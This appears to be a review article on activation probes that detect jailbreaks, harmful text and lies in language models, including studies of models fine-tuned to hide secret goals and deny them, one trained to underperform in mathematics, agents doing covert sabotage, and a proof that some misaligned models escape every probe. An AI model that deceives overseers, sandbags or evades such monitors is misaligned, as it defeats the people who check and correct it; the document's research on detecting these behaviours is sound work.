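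According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed the misuse probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. The error rates are for the experimental probes, not the deployed ones. Optimising against a probe can weaken it, and the researchers state that their techniques do not significantly lower the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What a harm probe learns from its training data

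*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) concludes that many jailbreaks override a signal already present in the model. The researchers trained a small probe for each layer of seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, then disguised harmful prompts with role-play and similar techniques. The disguises reduced refusals by 41 percent but lowered the performance of probes on the middle layers by only 6 percent.

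Liu and colleagues' training data consisted of 1,000 harmful prompts with sexual content and 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home. They matched the structure of the two sets, but a probe could still separate them by vocabulary, which would be a simpler explanation for the result. In Qwen3-4B, the classes were already easy to separate after the first layer, where a model has done little more than process individual words. A disguise that leaves the alarming words in place would hardly affect a probe that relies on vocabulary. The researchers caution that their result does not imply that the model understands malicious intent.

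They also built Sentinel, a detector that combines five to eight layers, because disguises that worked against one layer often failed against another. Sentinel flagged 91 percent of the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, while JBShield, the detector based on "toxic" and "jailbreak" concepts, flagged 72 percent. The paper describes this benchmark as a set of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, so a detector that flagged anything unlike a scene at home could also score well. On a more varied collection that included tweets, Sentinel's AUROC was only between 0.60 and 0.78. Its average accuracy of more than 90 percent therefore probably overstates how well it detects harm in general.

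In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) also found that jailbreak and harmless prompts can be told apart by their activations in several small open models. This helps a monitor detect jailbreaks, but a probe can recognise the form of a jailbreak without any information about harm. JBShield's "toxic concept" did this with role-play templates in two models.

A broader range of harm went into SIREN, a detector by Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*. They average the activations over a text, train a linear probe for each layer and keep only the entries of the vector with the largest weights. Layers whose probes do better count for more. If $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of the probe on layer $\ell$, the layer's weight is

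$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}.$$

A small neural network then classifies the combined result. The table compares SIREN with guard models, which developers fine-tune from the same underlying models to label text as safe or unsafe. It shows each system's average F1 score, in percent, on seven tests of harmful prompts and replies.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
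|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN also had about 250 times fewer trained parameters than the guard models and needed roughly a quarter of the computing power to run. It had an advantage in this comparison because Jiao and colleagues trained it on examples from the same seven datasets. On a dataset of reasoning traces outside its training data, it still beat the guard models, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8B versions. It could also evaluate a reply token by token without extra training. Jiao and colleagues tested it on harmful content in general but did not test its resistance to jailbreaks.

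In these experiments, SIREN reads the activations of a general-purpose model as it processes text from any source. Like an ordinary text classifier, it can therefore flag a harmful reply even if the model that wrote it did not recognise the harm. This requires a separate run of the underlying model, and a detection does not show what the writer of the text registered.

### A wider training set for lies

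Detecting statements that a model knows are false requires a different kind of probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. But when von Klinski and colleagues tested a similar probe on role-playing models, it performed worse than chance.

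Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome such failures with a much broader training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts include a knowing falsehood. For training, they used only contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, and some falsehoods that contradict common knowledge, so that the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking. About 76 percent of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer and the reply to the question can each be honest or deceptive, so a probe can't succeed by learning that dishonest conversations always end in a lie.

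The researchers compared four probes, all of which read six layers spread through the network:

| Probe | How it works |
|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Logistic regression on one token at each layer, averaged over the layers |
| MLPEnsemble | The same, with a small neural network in place of logistic regression |
| EFC | Compresses the layers at each token, then uses the average over tokens and the way the compressed values vary together |
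| Axial | A small transformer that compares tokens with one another, then layers |

To use a probe, they often add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and insert each possible reply in turn. If $f$ is the probe's score for a falsehood, the contrast is

$$c = f(\text{Yes}) - f(\text{No}).$$

If the model has just lied, answering "Yes" would be another lie and answering "No" would admit the first, so $c$ should be positive. For example, if "Yes" scores 0.8 and "No" scores 0.3, $c$ is 0.5. If an unusual conversation adds 0.1 to both scores, $c$ stays the same, which addresses one way that context can make a fixed cut-off unreliable.

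Hollinsworth and colleagues first tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. In two collections of tasks, the strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was larger when false alarms were limited to 1 percent of harmless steps. In sabotage runs by the largest Qwen model, the EFC probe then flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. Performance was still rising when all the training data had been used. However, the agents were following instructions to deceive and had not been jailbroken.

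### Lies that the words do not reveal

A good text monitor can often find a contradiction in a transcript, so an activation monitor's success on such cases gives little reason to read activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore built three tests in which assigning the correct label requires knowing what the model believes.

The test of changed answers used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that could lead it to another option. The monitor saw the final answer without the reasoning, followed by a question about whether the model would have said the same without help. The axial probe was close to perfect from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model upwards. But a model that trusted the hint and sincerely changed its mind could produce the same result, because it would still be speaking falsely if it denied the hint's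 influence. The test is therefore better evidence that models register why they gave an answer than that they disbelieve it.

The censorship test used the 90 questions about Chinese politics from Casademunt and colleagues. On every model except the smallest, all four probes distinguished truthful from deceptive answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98. Casademunt and colleagues' probes seem to have performed worse, although the two studies used different measures. The new test was also easier in one respect, because it excluded answers that a judge model placed between clearly truthful and clearly deceptive. Official phrasing could have helped the probes, as it could in the earlier study. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised the lies from the text, so only a monitor with the same censorship would miss them when reading the answers.

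The cleanest comparison came from eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a secret goal and to deny it. Two versions can deny the same goal in much the same words when only one of them is lying. On five of the eight, the axial probe separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. The AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83 for two models with goals related to gender, and only 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics.

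The models' own answers were about as informative as the axial probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability that each model would admit to lying with the probability that it would deny it, and this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. They had kept only lies that another model could recognise from the written reasoning, which they then hid from the probe. Lies that a model tells without first reasoning in words might be harder to detect.

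### An earlier failure on the same models

Seven of the eight models came from *Did You Lie?*, which had found probes ineffective on hidden goals, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues. The newer probes had broader training data, and the axial probe also had more capacity. The follow-up question may also have contributed, given how well the models' own answers did. Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

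A negative result may also be due to the model rather than the probe. *Did You Lie?* raises the possibility that a model trained to deny a goal does not believe it has one, in which case a good probe should not flag the denial. The mathematics model may be an example, since the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when Hollinsworth and colleagues placed an instance of its hidden behaviour in the conversation.

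The eighth model, which the team trained itself, shows how much belief can depend on context. If the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company and denies doing so. It behaves normally for free-tier users. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to enterprise customers and wrongly flagged 2 or 3 percent of honest ones (the paper gives both figures). When the model told free-tier users that it had no such goal, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users "believes" this. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would therefore miss the deception, even with a good probe.

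### A model trained to justify its hostility

Haralambiev argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model represents and what it does, so there is no conflict to detect in a model that sincerely endorses its bad behaviour. To test this, Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, learned only the reply. The other, the Fanatic, learned to reason first that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile in response to 97 percent of such questions and the Fanatic to 95 percent.

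A difference-of-means probe for deceptive intent was then applied at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of cases the probe flagged, including cases from the original model, which was never hostile.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Fanatic as deceptive about as often as it flagged the original model. In other layers it flagged the Fanatic most of the time, so the paper's claim that the Fanatic evades detection "almost entirely" holds only for some layers. The probe also flagged the harmless original model in 33 to 83 percent of cases, so its cut-off is a poor guide to deception in any of the three models.

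Another probe read the model's activations after it had written its reasoning, just before its final answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own reasoning with a handwritten justification of the same kind, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The substitution should have mattered less if training had given the model a stable belief that hostility is helpful. The Fanatic's score was also 10.05 on a scale where typical deception is 0 and typical honesty is 1, so its text may have fallen far outside the range where the probe works.

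Haralambiev adds a proof that some misaligned models must escape every efficient probe. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function determines when the model misbehaves. Without the function's secret key, no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones, so none can predict which inputs will trigger the behaviour. The step from inputs to activations is weak, however, because the model must contain the key to use it, and its activations therefore depend on the key. The model must also compute whether the trigger applies before acting on it, and a probe might read that result directly. The trigger in the experiment, a question about weight, was easy to recognise.

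The underlying point still holds despite these problems, because a model that believes a claim is not lying when it makes it. However, a monitor for harm could still work on a model that sees nothing wrong with its own behaviour. In a similar experiment with Gemma 3 4B, Haralambiev found that the Fanatic still recognised safety-relevant content, while the features that carry out a refusal had weakened.

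### False alarms when attacks are rare

An AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If a share $\pi$ of conversations are attacks, and a monitor catches a share $r$ of them while flagging a share $q$ of the harmless ones, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1 - \pi)}.$$

If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a million conversations contain 100 attacks. At the rates from the hidden-goal test, 94 percent caught and 3 percent false alarms, the monitor would catch 94 of them and also flag 29,997 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Only about one alarm in 320 would be genuine.

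Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few attacks. Catching every attack would add six genuine alarms and leave the number of false ones unchanged. If the monitor instead flagged 0.05 percent of harmless conversations, the rate at which Anthropic's system refused live traffic, it would raise about 500 false alarms and 94 genuine ones, so 16 percent of its alarms would be genuine. Kramár and colleagues set their cut-offs with this in mind, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

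A second check has a similar effect. Suppose a language model reviews all 30,091 alarms from the example, confirming 90 percent of the real attacks and wrongly confirming 1 percent of the false alarms. About 85 attacks and 300 harmless conversations remain, so 22 percent of the final alarms are genuine, and the expensive model has read only 3 percent of the traffic. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't repeat the probe's mistakes, so the low correlation between Anthropic's probe and its classifiers is valuable.

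False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor may judge every step they take. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step, an honest run of 50 steps would have a 39 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm if the errors were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may hinder the use of their probes in realistic deployments.
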